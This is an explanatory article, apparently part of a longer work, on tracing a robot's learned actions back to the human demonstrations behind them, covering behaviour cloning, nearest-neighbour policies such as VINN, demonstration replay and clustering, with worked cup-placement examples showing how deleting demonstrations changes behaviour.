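# Tracing learned robot behaviour to demonstrations so that people can correct it

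## What does it mean to trace a robot's action to a demonstration?

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it instead of writing a program. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) illustrates the need for this with a cleaning robot on its first day in an unfamiliar kitchen. Each house has its own layout and rules (in the book's example, the knife with the red handle must stay out of the dishwasher or it will rust), and no manufacturer can program all of them in advance. Owners therefore have to be able to teach the robot themselves, and they need a way to do it without programming, which most of them cannot do.

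Teaching produces a policy, the function that chooses the robot's action from what it observes. For a robot arm the observation is usually a camera image plus the positions of the joints, and the action is a short movement. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions in which a person performs the task, often by steering the arm remotely. Behaviour cloning, the most direct route from demonstrations to a policy, treats every recorded moment as an exercise with a known answer: given observation $s$, the person did $a$. Training adjusts the policy until its answers come close to the person's. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, write the quantity that training makes small as

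$$\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|H}\sum_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\xi$ is one of them, $H$ is its length, $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the policy $\pi$ that training adjusts, and $\ell$ is the penalty for departing from what the person did. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded, and it weights careless and careful demonstrations equally.

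Suppose someone records forty demonstrations of putting a cup on a coaster, and in one of them mistakenly puts it on the table a few centimetres to the left. The trained robot usually places the cup on the coaster but occasionally sets it down beside it. The owner wants to know which recording caused this so they can delete or fix it. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes nearly this situation on a real robot. In 30 of its 130 demonstrations, the operator released the cup at a displaced point, where it toppled. A policy retrained without those 30 succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials. The experimenters already knew which demonstrations to remove, whereas the owner in our example has to find the faulty recording first. Explaining an output by finding the training examples responsible for it is called instance attribution.

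### How a small error leaves the demonstrations behind

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use resemble those it met in training. A robot breaks this assumption because each action changes its next observation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The camera now shows a cup hanging at an angle, and no demonstrator recorded what to do with it. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and the robot moves further from the situations in its training data. Researchers call this compounding error.

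Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how a learned policy's mistakes can compound, using a result that two of them had proved a year earlier. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations the demonstrator visited, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps, compared with about $T\epsilon$ if it stayed in those situations. With one error per thousand steps and a task of a hundred steps, that is ten mistakes rather than a tenth of a mistake. Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs the learned policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been in the situations the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to $T$, provided the expert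 could have recovered from the policy's errors within a few steps.

For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and positions, the worst case is worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that on some tasks any smooth, deterministic imitator accumulates error exponentially in the length of the task, even though the physical system itself damps out disturbances. The paper also identified ways to avoid this, some of which are already used in practice. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that committing to several actions at a time before observing again is enough in systems that are stable on their own. In less stable systems, adding noise to the expert's movements during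 recording helps because the data then include small deviations and the recoveries from them.

So exponential drift is avoidable, at least in theory, but recovery is still poor in practice. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) is a benchmark of how well manipulation models recover when something has gone wrong. After a failure, their average success rate fell from 35.5% to 4.0% on one suite of tasks and from 26.2% to 0.3% on another.

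Tracing can lead to the wrong demonstration because the mistake a person notices may come well after the mistake that caused it. Suppose recording 12 causes the gripper to close a centimetre too high on a cup. The cup swings, the camera image matches nothing in the data, and the policy lets go too early, imitating the release in recording 31. If the owner asks why the robot let go, the trace will lead to recording 31, but that is a good demonstration, and deleting it won't fix the grasp.

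### Resemblance, use and dependence

Someone who calls a demonstration "responsible" for an action may be making any of three claims, and they are easy to run together.

One claim is that the demonstration resembles the robot's present situation. Whether that is true depends on the choice of similarity measure and on nothing else about the policy. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe a physician who sees a new patient and is reminded of one from two weeks ago. They add that the reminder should come from similar symptoms, not hair colour. Explaining a decision by showing a similar stored example is called case-based explanation. Engineers can do this for any policy, even with a recording they held back for testing, which cannot have affected the policy.

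A stronger claim is that the demonstration was used in computing the action. Some policies look up the most similar stored observations and copy or average their actions, so one can print a list of the examples used. For a neural network, the claim is uninformative because it is true of every demonstration. Each one contributed a term to the training sum above, and the network consults none of them when the robot moves.

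The claim that matters most to somebody holding a delete button is dependence: without this example, the robot would have acted differently. Agia and colleagues define data attribution in this sense. If $f$ is whatever one cares about in the policy's behaviour, the effect of leaving out example $z$ is

$$f\big(\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus z)\big) - f\big(\theta(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

that is, $f$ for the policy trained without $z$, minus $f$ for the policy as it is. The policy trained without $z$ is a counterfactual policy, one that would exist if certain examples had never contributed. For a neural network the direct way to obtain it is to retrain, which is slow, and influence functions are a way to estimate the difference without doing so.

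An invented example shows how the three differ. The robot copies the release point from whichever recording began with the cup in the most similar place. Today the cup stands 20 cm from the edge of the table.

| Recording | Cup's starting distance from the edge | Where the person released it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 cm | 5 cm left of the coaster |
| 8 | 22 cm | 5 cm left of the coaster |
| 9 | 26 cm | on the coaster |

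The robot copies recording 7 and misses the coaster by 5 cm. Recording 7 resembles the situation, and the robot used it, but the error did not depend on it. When the owner deletes recording 7 and tries again, recording 8 is the closest match, and the robot puts the cup in the same wrong place because the same person made the same mistake in both recordings. Deleting only recording 8 would have changed nothing either. When the owner deletes both, the robot puts the cup on the coaster.

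So removing either recording alone may not change the robot's action, even when removing both would. This is not unusual, because people repeat their habits. In the experiment with the toppled cups, 30 demonstrations were faulty, so removing any one would have left 29 others pointing to the same spot. Agia and colleagues therefore define dataset cleaning as a search for the best *set* of $k$ demonstrations to remove, although scoring demonstrations one at a time takes far less computation.

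A robot's action can also depend on demonstrations that don't resemble it. Training uses all the recordings to adjust the same neural network parameters, so demonstrations of wiping the table might change how the network represents the table's edge, and therefore where the robot puts the cup. Someone searching for demonstrations similar to the cup placement would miss the wiping ones.

Work on choosing training data for robots also distinguishes how relevant or good a demonstration looks from how it affects the policy. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and Yelandur (2026) built a system that proposes which demonstrations a person should record next. It uses attribution to estimate how the new recordings affect the policy, rather than relying only on their apparent relevance to the task, and uses that estimate in the next round of proposals. Agia and colleagues found that intuitive measures of a demonstration's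 quality sometimes picked data that produced a worse policy than a random choice would have. They also point out that a successful demonstration can still harm the policy trained on it. A similar demonstration is therefore useful for showing a person what the robot took the situation to be, but its similarity is weak grounds for deleting it.

### Pointing at the input instead

Most people who have seen an explanation of a neural network have seen a heatmap marking the parts of an image that contributed to the network's output. This is input attribution, which shows what in the robot's input contributed to an action, not which demonstrations the robot learned it from. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, applied it to simulated robot arms that reached for a target, inserted a peg and opened a door, and to a real two-armed Baxter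 robot. They traced each motor command back through the network to the pixels and joint readings that contributed to it. Some of the highlighted spots were on the target or the arm, as one would hope. Others were on irrelevant parts of the scene, and in the door-opening task these scored higher than the relevant ones. The robot still succeeded at all the tasks.

For the cup, such a heatmap might highlight the coaster or a shadow on the table, which could be a useful hint about what confuses the policy. But it doesn't identify a recording that the owner could delete or relabel. The two kinds of explanation also differ in how well people can check them. Kim and Choi note that there is no true value for a pixel's relevance to compare a heatmap with, so they ran three methods and looked for agreement. People can test whether an action depends on a demonstration by retraining the policy without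 that demonstration and running the robot, although this takes a lot of time and computation, and chance in training blurs the result.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

Long before current robot learning, researchers had the idea that a machine might act by recalling particular episodes, and that a person might improve it by amending those episodes. In case-based reasoning, which grew out of work on human memory in the early 1980s, a program solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. The method was already used in industry by the time of Aamodt and Plaza's survey. At Lockheed in Palo Alto, a system that stored earlier oven loads had been helping staff since 1990 to decide which aircraft parts to heat-treat together.

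Aamodt and Plaza describe the process as a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain what is worth keeping. In the cup example, the robot retrieves a recording, reuses its release point, and misses the coaster. The owner moves the cup onto the coaster, and the robot retains the corrected example. A correction in this sense is a human intervention recorded as a situation and the action the robot should have taken in it.

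People take part mainly in revision, where a teacher may judge the proposed solution and a user may repair it. The solution can also be tested in the real world or a simulator, and some programs repair their own failures. People can also help with retrieval. PROTOS, a classification program from the 1980s, prompted its user to explain any feature of a new problem that it did not recognise, and other programs prompted the user to confirm a match. At the retaining step, the program stores a solution supplied by the user as an entirely new case. Aamodt and Plaza leave reuse to the program, which either copies or adapts the old solution.

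Retaining can also change how cases are matched. Several of the programs in the survey raised or lowered the weight of features depending on whether the cases those features retrieved had been useful. If the kitchen robot matches recordings by the colour of the cup, the fault is in the matching. The recording it retrieved may be fine, in which case deleting it would be the wrong repair.

The survey distinguishes this rich, interactive style from instance-based reasoning, which stores large numbers of simple examples as lists of numbers and aims at automated learning "with no user in the loop". A robot policy that looks up stored observations is much closer to the instance-based kind, and research on tracing and correction in effect tries to put the user back in the loop. The robot also poses a difficulty that diagnosis and oven-loading mostly did not. It repeats the retrieve and reuse steps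 of the cycle many times in a single attempt, and each reuse determines the situation for which it must retrieve next.

### An action, an outcome or a person

The narrowest thing to explain is a single action, such as why the gripper opened where it did. Agia and colleagues call the effect of one recorded moment on one later action its action influence. They stress that it identifies the data behind a movement but doesn't show whether the movement was a good one. A demonstration may have shaped everything the robot does with cups, including its successes.

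The second target they define is the outcome of whole episodes. They score each attempt at the task $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure, add up a demonstration's influence on all the actions in the attempt, multiply by the score, and average over many attempts. The result is negative if the demonstration pushed the robot towards what it did in failed attempts, and near zero if it pushed equally hard in as many successes as failures, however large its part in each movement. The outcome is usually what the owner cares about. Because the sum covers the entire attempt, this method can also pick up the bad grasp in recording 12, which someone tracing only the final release would miss. However, somebody has to run the robot repeatedly and record how each attempt ended.

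Attribution can also target the person who taught the behaviour. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) considers a robot that goes on learning from several users after delivery, and asks what it takes to remove one user's corrections. Earlier work on removal compared the result with a policy retrained on a fixed dataset with some rows missing, whereas this paper compares it with a rerun of the deployment without that user. The two comparisons can involve different policies. Suppose Anna corrects the robot in the first week and Ben in the second. Ben is responding to the mistakes of a robot that Anna has already changed. Without her, the robot would have made different mistakes, and Ben would have made different corrections. Deleting Anna's recordings leaves Ben's unchanged, so the result is not necessarily the policy that would exist if Anna had never corrected the robot.

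## How does a nearest-neighbour policy choose an action, and which demonstrations does it name?

A nearest-neighbour policy looks up stored observations similar to the current one and copies or averages their actions. The examples behind an action are easy to print, but the list is easy to misread and leaves out one important part of the policy.

### Averaging nearby examples

Nearest-neighbour policies are older than deep learning. Aha and Salzberg (1994), in *Learning to Catch*, tried several nearest-neighbour methods on a simulated robot that had to catch a flying ball. In a 1993 study of ball-catching, they had used a program that could already catch to supply the right action whenever the robot made a mistake. Other researchers had recommended local regression, a more complex method related to nearest neighbours, for this kind of task. Local regression beat the simpler methods on many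 problems but had trouble with ball-catching, perhaps because the task was too non-linear.

Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, surveyed this family of methods. Suppose the memory holds inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, and the robot needs an output for a new input $q$, the query. A distance function $d$ measures how far each stored input is from the query, and a weighting function $K$ turns short distances into large weights. The simplest prediction is the weighted average

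$$\hat{y}(q) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(d(x_i,q))}{\sum_i K(d(x_i,q))}$$

This value is also the single constant that best fits the stored outputs when errors on nearby examples count for more. Locally weighted regression instead fits a line or a plane to the nearby examples and takes its value at the query. It then discards the fit and makes a new one for the next query.

Whether the policy averages nearby examples or fits a line through them, its prediction is a weighted sum of stored outputs, so one can work out what each example contributed. With plain averaging, the contributions are easy to read because the weights are positive and add up to one. A fitted line can give negative weights, which are harder to interpret. If two examples lie at positions 1 and 2, with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the query is at 3, the line through them predicts $2y_2 - y_1$. The example at position 1 has a weight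 of minus one, so if the person had moved further to the right there, the robot would move less far to the right. Showing someone that example as the reason for the robot's movement would be confusing.

Early robots mostly used these methods to learn from their own attempts, not to imitate people. *Locally Weighted Learning for Control* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) describes a billiards robot that chose its shots using a memory of earlier shots and their results. Tracing one of its shots would lead to other shots by the robot, with no demonstrator's mistake to find. Imitating people from camera images also requires a good way to measure how similar two images are, which is much harder than comparing ball positions.

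### One step of VINN

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) describes VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbours), a system that learns the measure of similarity separately from the behaviour. VINN compares images with a neural network and chooses actions by plain weighted averaging.

People recorded the demonstrations with a camera mounted on a reacher-grabber, the kind sold for picking up litter. Software reconstructed how the camera moved between frames, and that movement became the recorded action. To make the encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, the team started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on the demonstration frames using a method called BYOL. BYOL makes two versions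 of an image by cropping, recolouring or blurring it in different ways, and trains the network to give similar outputs for both. It does not use the recorded actions. The finished encoder converts each demonstration frame into 2,048 numbers, which the system stores with the action that followed.

When the robot runs, each step goes like this:

1. The wrist camera takes an image, and the encoder turns it into an embedding $e$.
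2. The program computes the straight-line distance from $e$ to every stored embedding.
3. It keeps the $k$ closest, $e^{(1)},\dots,e^{(k)}$, with their actions $a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(k)}$.
4. It averages those actions, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(-\text{distance})$:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\big(-\lVert e-e^{(i)}\rVert_2\big)\,a^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\big(-\lVert e-e^{(i)}\rVert_2\big)}$$

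The robot makes the movement, takes another image and starts again. Logging the trace takes almost no extra work. Pari and colleagues' published pseudocode already keeps a data path alongside each distance and action, although it doesn't use the path to compute the movement.

A few hand-set numbers also affect what the robot does. The team scaled down every movement to allow for errors in the camera reconstruction. For each experiment, they also tuned the rule that turned the averaged gripper value into a command such as open or closed. If a robot like this lets go of a cup too early, the cause may be that rule rather than the neighbours.

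Encoding an image took about 0.074 seconds and searching the stored frames about 0.038, so the robot could do roughly nine lookups a second. The search time grows in proportion to the number of stored frames, because the simple version of the search checks every one. The team considered this acceptable for small sets of demonstrations, and indexing software can speed up much larger searches.

### What the weights do and don't tell you

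Suppose the robot is carrying a cup towards the coaster and uses $k=3$. The three closest stored frames are A, B and C, at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. In A and B the person moved the cup 2 cm to the right (+2), and in C the person moved it 4 cm to the left (−4). The values of $\exp(-\text{distance})$ are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.41. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, and so the action is

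$$0.447\times 2 + 0.331\times 2 + 0.222\times(-4) \approx +0.67\ \text{cm}$$

Deleting frame C changes the robot's action more than C's 22% weight suggests. The program still uses three neighbours, so frame D, at distance 1.0 with an action of +2, takes C's place. All three recorded actions are now +2, and the robot moves 2 cm to the right. The table shows what happens when the owner deletes each frame in turn and D replaces it.

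| Frame deleted | Its weight | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.67 cm |
| A | 45% | +0.23 cm |
| B | 33% | +0.47 cm |
| C | 22% | +2.00 cm |

Deleting the frame with the least weight changes the movement by 1.3 cm, about three times as much as deleting the frame with the most. To see why, write $u_i$ for $\exp(-\text{distance})$ and $U$ for the sum of the original three. If frame $j$ goes and frame $r$ replaces it, the action changes by

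$$\frac{u_j(\hat{a}-a_j) + u_r(a_r-\hat{a})}{U-u_j+u_r}$$

The first term multiplies the deleted frame's weight by how far its action was from the average. C's action was much further from the average than A's. The second term depends on the replacement frame, which wasn't in the original list. A printout of neighbours and weights therefore isn't enough to predict what a deletion will do.

The owner can test whether a frame affects the present action by deleting it and repeating the search. Atkeson and colleagues point out that a prediction with one example removed takes no more computation than a prediction with it. If the encoder stays the same, deleting any single frame outside the $k$ nearest has no effect on the present action, so testing every frame in the memory takes only $k$ extra searches. But this covers only one step. Someone has to run the robot again to see how a deletion affects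 the whole task.

The owner will probably want to delete a whole recording, because neighbouring frames in a video look alike. If only C is deleted, its replacement could easily be the frame just before it in the same demonstration, with nearly the same image and the same leftward movement. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) avoid part of this problem in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, where they investigate how much of a VLA's success simple lookup can match. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large pretrained model that maps images and instructions to robot actions.) Their nearest-neighbour policy stores the source demonstration with every entry and allows at most one neighbour from each demonstration. They set this limit so that the policy wouldn't rely too heavily on a single recording, but it also makes the trace clearer, because ten neighbours come from ten different demonstrations.

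The weights also don't show whether the present situation resembles any of the demonstrations. If A, B and C had been at distances of 10.2, 10.5 and 10.9, their weights would have been the same, because adding the same amount to every distance cancels out in the division. A robot facing something completely unfamiliar still gets $k$ neighbours with weights that add up to 100%. A useful trace should therefore include the raw distances, which do show how close the demonstrations are. Atkeson and colleagues suggest setting a limit beyond which the robot stops relying on its memory and chooses its action another way. The limit depends on the task, and the user has to choose it.

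The designer also chooses how sharply the weights fall with distance. Grachev and colleagues divide the distance by a number called the temperature before taking the exponential. With a temperature of 0.1, frame A in the cup example would get 95% of the weight, and the robot would move almost 2 cm to the right even with C still in the memory. The demonstrations and the three names in the trace would stay the same.

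Nobody in the example moved the cup by the average, 0.67 cm to the right. If a glass had been in the way, and two people had gone round it on the right and one on the left, the average could have taken the cup straight into the glass. VINN assumes that an average of valid actions is also valid, but Atkeson and colleagues describe cases where averaging gives the wrong action. Grachev and colleagues guarded against this by giving less weight to neighbours whose actions disagreed with the main group. Removing this safeguard changed their success rate by at most one percentage point, so conflicting neighbours seem to have mattered little in their simulated tasks. They may matter more in tasks that people perform in several different ways.

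An example that conflicts with its neighbours is an obvious one to inspect. Atkeson and colleagues describe methods that predict each stored example from the others, then give less weight to those that fit badly or drop them. Such a method might well pick out frame C, but it wouldn't show whether C was a slip of the hand or the only recording in which someone avoided the glass.

### How well VINN opened doors

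Pari and colleagues tested VINN on a real robot by having it try to open cabinet doors. Three people recorded 71 demonstrations in their kitchens. The single-armed mobile robot then tried to grasp the handle and pull the door open on three of the recorded cabinets, ten times each. It started about 15 cm from the door, with a random sideways offset of up to 5 cm. They compared VINN with methods including ordinary behaviour cloning from images and a version of cloning that used VINN's encoder but trained a small network to predict the action instead of looking it up.

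| Method | Handle grasped | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from images | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning with VINN's encoder | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Lookup with ImageNet encoder only | 20% | 0% |
| VINN | 80% | 80% |

The fairest test of the lookup itself is the comparison between VINN and cloning with the same encoder. VINN opened 24 doors out of 30 and cloning opened 16. With so few trials the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but the result suggests that a traceable policy need not be worse than an untraceable one when there are only a few dozen demonstrations. Cloning can catch up when it has more demonstrations. On recorded pushing and stacking tasks, cloning from images could then do better than lookup, though the team measured only how closely each method predicted the person's action.

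The team then covered parts of one cabinet and ran ten trials for each arrangement.

| What was covered | Cloning with VINN's encoder | VINN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% |
| Signs and handle | 10% | 70% |
| Signs, handle and one bin | 0% | 50% |
| Signs, handle and both bins | 0% | 0% |

Cloning did slightly better than VINN on the uncovered cabinet but almost always failed once parts of it were covered. The paper's introduction gives success rates in "novel scenes" of 40% for VINN and 3.3% for cloning. These are averages over the three covered conditions, so the "novel scenes" were all the same familiar cabinet with parts hidden. Pari and colleagues suggest that VINN is more robust because, when the robot drifts off course, the movements stored in similar frames tend to bring it back towards the centre, which would limit compounding error. This is plausible, but the trials don't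 separate it from other explanations. With both bins covered, VINN still found its $k$ neighbours at every step but failed every trial.

The number of neighbours affects both performance and the length of the trace. In recorded data, Pari and colleagues found that too few neighbours could make movements jerky, while too many could let unrelated examples affect the action. They saw no significant improvement beyond 20. Grachev and colleagues measured the effect on success in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, using 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Their policy succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 attempts with 13 neighbours, and between 4 and 32 neighbours made little difference. Copying only the nearest example shortens the trace to one demonstration, but it reduced success to 78.6%.

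Other refinements make the trace longer but help less. The version that reached 91.7% retrieved a short sequence of future actions at every step and blended the overlapping sequences, so a single movement could depend on several successive searches, each with 13 neighbours. Removing the blending changed success by no more than one percentage point, so in this case a designer could make the trace much simpler with almost no loss in performance.

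### The encoder is the part without a trace

The trace in VINN is exact only in that the robot's movement can be calculated from the distances and the stored actions. The distances come from the encoder, and the memory doesn't show why the encoder put A at 0.2 and C at 0.9. If the encoder is sensitive to the colour of the cup, a robot looking at a red cup will mostly retrieve recordings of red cups, and there may be nothing wrong with any of those recordings.

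In the door experiment, lookup with the ImageNet encoder alone opened no doors, although it used the same 71 demonstrations and the same averaging as VINN. Training the encoder further on the demonstration images raised the success rate to 80%. On recorded data, the mean squared error of the predicted actions was 0.098 for the ImageNet encoder and 0.092 for VINN's, so someone checking the two systems on recordings could have found both convincing.

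The encoder's training method also matters, because it changes which demonstrations count as similar. On the recorded pushing task, VINN's error was 0.243, worse than the 0.212 from a baseline that ignored the camera and played the average action for each moment of the task. When Pari and colleagues kept the same demonstrations but replaced BYOL with another way of training an encoder without labels, the error fell to 0.150.

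Grachev and colleagues found equally large effects in simulation. Comparing raw pixels instead of embeddings reduced success from 91.7% to 57.2%. They also took encoders from nine vision-language-action models and used each for a simpler lookup. With the image-and-language part of one model, π0, lookup succeeded in 86.9% of attempts before the model was trained on LIBERO and in 17.9% afterwards. For most of the other models, lookup worked about as well or better after this training.

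Grachev and colleagues' own basic encoder was an ordinary ImageNet network that they didn't train any further. Lookup with it alone reached 88.7%, whereas VINN opened no doors with the ImageNet encoder, so ImageNet training alone can work in some settings. Grachev and colleagues used features from a middle layer that preserved the positions of objects in the image, and they worked in simulation with far more demonstrations. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered.

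An encoder can also retain some influence from a demonstration that the owner has deleted. If the owner of a VINN robot deletes one of the 71 demonstrations, no later search can return its frames or actions, but its images still have some effect on all the distances because the encoder trained on them. Removing that effect would mean repeating the encoder's training, which took about three and a half hours for the door task, whereas a search takes a fraction of a second. The mistaken action has no remaining effect, because the encoder never trained on actions. Grachev and colleagues used a frozen encoder, so deleted images have no effect on the network either, although some scaling factors and settings still depend on the demonstrations.

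It is possible to test an encoder without understanding it. Averaging only makes sense if images that the encoder treats as similar call for similar actions, and Grachev and colleagues propose a measure of this called Local Action Consistency. It takes a demonstration frame outside the memory, with known future actions $a_q$, and compares two averages:

$$\mathrm{LAC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between } a_q \text{ and its neighbours' actions}}{\text{mean squared difference between } a_q \text{ and all actions from the same task}}$$

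A score of one means that the neighbours' actions match the person's exactly, and zero means that they match no better than actions from frames picked at random from the same task. The version of π0 that performed so badly scored 0.55, while the other encoders scored between 0.76 and 0.88. The measure is good at catching a broken encoder but doesn't reliably rank encoders of similar quality. The owner also couldn't tell from a low score whether the problem was the cup's colour, the lighting or something else.

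They then used a version of this measure to train an extra layer on top of the ImageNet encoder, and success rose from 91.7% to 93.0%. But the extra layer makes tracing harder, because the distances now depend on the actions in the demonstrations. If one of those actions was a mistake, deleting the recording no longer removes everything it contributed. Systems that pass the retrieved examples to another neural network, instead of averaging them, also lose the exact trace that averaging gives.

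### Replaying a whole demonstration

If a trace lists individual frames, a task of a hundred steps with ten neighbours per step gives a thousand entries, and few people will read them all. Some policies instead choose a whole demonstration and follow it, so the trace can be a single recording.

Di Palo and Johns (2023) built such a policy in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*. To teach it about an object, a person moves the gripper to a suitable starting position near the object. The robot takes a picture there, then moves by itself to random positions above and takes more. Finally, the person demonstrates the task once. This takes the person at most a minute per object.

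When the robot later sees an object, it searches its pictures for the most similar one and retrieves the demonstration that goes with it. A neural network then moves the gripper until the camera's view matches the picture from the start of that demonstration. The robot then repeats the recorded movements without using the camera to adjust them. If the object is a banana, for example, the robot retrieves the demonstration with a bottle lying on its side and grasps the banana in the same way. A person can tell at a glance why the robot chose that demonstration and whether the choice was a bad one.

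With one demonstration for each of ten objects, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts on those objects, 73% on new objects of the same kinds and 67% on objects of new kinds. VINN did poorly with so little data, though it overtook ordinary behaviour cloning when both had ten demonstrations per object. A separate test on six tasks compared replaying a recorded movement with learning the movement, after lining up the gripper in the same way for both. Replay succeeded 73% of the time with one demonstration. The learned policy succeeded 23% of the time with one demonstration and 62% with ten.

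Even when the trace contains only one recording, that recording may not have caused the failure. If the robot knocks over a new mug, it may have retrieved a recording of a bowl by mistake, the person may have demonstrated carelessly, or the network that lines up the gripper may have stopped a centimetre short. That network was trained on pictures of all the objects, so its errors don't come from any one demonstration, and deleting the retrieved recording would be the wrong way to fix them. The robot also repeats the search while lining up the gripper, and the retrieved recording can change as the view changes, so the log needs to show which one the robot finally replayed.

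This approach only works for tasks that need no adjustment along the way. Di Palo and Johns say that it can't yet push an object towards a target, because the robot would have to watch the object and respond. It also needs help when several objects are in view, or when there are several things to do with one object.

*Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) offers a compromise between following one recording and averaging many frames. It selects several whole demonstrations that pass close to the robot's current situation. Each supplies a local policy that suggests a movement, and the robot executes the weighted sum of these movements. The trace is a short list of recordings, but as in the cup example, the weights don't show what would happen without one of the recordings.

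*RE4* (Chawla and Shome, 2026) uses one demonstration at a time but can switch during the task. Chawla and Shome argue that VINN depends too heavily on having demonstrations close to the present situation, because it reuses actions as recorded. Their system estimates the object's position and orientation and finds a similar moment in a demonstration, taking into account whether the gripper is already holding something. It then shifts the recorded movement to fit the object's present position. If a cup is 10 cm further left than in the recording, the whole movement shifts 10 cm to the left. The system plans a path from the gripper's current position to the start of the shifted movement, carries out part of it and searches again. In one simulated run shown in the paper, it used demonstrations 45, 122 and 68 in turn.

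Chawla and Shome describe the result as exactly interpretable, and the trace does identify the source of each copied segment. But the robot's path also depends on a neural network's estimate of the object's position. In one version that network was trained on the demonstrations, and in another it is a large pretrained model. The robot also reaches the start of each segment by a path that a planner generated and no person demonstrated. If the gripper hits the cup on the way to the start of a segment from demonstration 122, the trace will list 122, even though the robot had not yet copied any of it.

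## What remains traceable when demonstrations are clustered or combined with a neural network?

A nearest-neighbour policy keeps every recorded frame and searches through them at each step. A clustered policy sorts the frames into groups beforehand. When the robot acts, it finds the group closest to the current situation and carries out that group's average action, or the action of its most typical member. This makes the search faster and gives a person one group to inspect instead of a long list of frames. Clustering also changes the effect of deleting a frame.

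### Forty frames in one group

Suppose a group holds 40 frames of people carrying a cup towards the coaster. In 39 of them the person moved the cup 2 cm to the right, and in one the person moved it 4 cm to the left. The group's action is the average:

$$\frac{39\times 2 + 1\times(-4)}{40} = 1.85\ \text{cm}$$

The robot can show its owner the whole group, the frame nearest the group's centre, and any frames whose actions are far from the average. The leftward frame is easy to spot, since its action is almost 6 cm from the average and all the others are within 0.15 cm.

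Deleting it makes little difference, though. If a group of $n$ frames has average action $\bar a$, removing a frame with action $a_j$ changes the average by $(\bar a - a_j)/(n-1)$, which here is 5.85 divided by 39, or 0.15 cm. When the robot averaged only three neighbours, deleting the one leftward frame changed the movement by 1.33 cm. Grouping therefore protects the robot from one person's slip, but it also weakens a correction. If the owner adds one frame showing that the cup shouldn't move sideways, the average falls only from 1.85 to 1.80 cm.

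If the robot copies the most typical frame instead of averaging, the leftward frame has no effect on the movement. But then a single frame determines what the robot does in every situation assigned to the group, so a mistake in that frame affects all of those situations.

The odd frame may be the only recording in which someone avoided a glass, as frame C was in the nearest-neighbour example. If so, the owner should split the group instead of deleting the frame.

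Deleting a frame can also change the groups. K-means, a common way to form them, looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each frame and its group's centre. Suppose it has to divide these four frames into two groups by the cup's distance from the table's edge.

| Frame | Cup's distance from the edge | Recorded movement |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 cm | 4 cm right |
| Q | 20 cm | 2 cm right |
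| R | 29 cm | 2 cm right |
| S | 40 cm | 3 cm left (a mistake) |

The best grouping puts P with Q and R with S. If the cup is 11 cm from the edge, the robot uses the first pair and moves 3 cm to the right. When the owner deletes S, the program regroups the remaining frames into P alone and Q with R, and for a cup at 11 cm the robot now moves 4 cm instead of 3. Deleting S, a mistake at one end of the table, has therefore changed the robot's behaviour at the other end. In a nearest-neighbour policy with a fixed encoder, deleting a frame can't change what the robot does in situations where that frame isn't among the nearest neighbours.

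An engineer could keep the old groups and recalculate only the average of the group that lost a frame. The change then stays local, but P and Q were grouped together only because of the deleted frame, S, so the policy still differs from the one that would exist if nobody had recorded S.

### Clusters as a modelling tool and as an explanation

Robot researchers have mostly used clusters for purposes other than explanation. Behavior Transformers, for example, group the recorded actions and train a neural network to choose a group and then adjust its central action. This helps when people do a task in several ways, because the network can pick one way instead of averaging them. But each group collects similar movements rather than similar situations, so knowing that the robot chose the "2 cm to the right" group doesn't help its owner understand why it moved right.

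Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, intended their clusters as explanations. In one of their tasks, a person and a robot each had to fetch a treasure from an on-screen maze. Doors blocked the treasures and opened only while one of the two stood on a button, so the partners had to agree on an order. The team used k-means to group the strategies that a model had learned from recordings of pairs of people. For each group, they found "landmark" states that all of the group's recorded attempts passed through. They showed people pictures of these landmarks, with short descriptions written by a language model.

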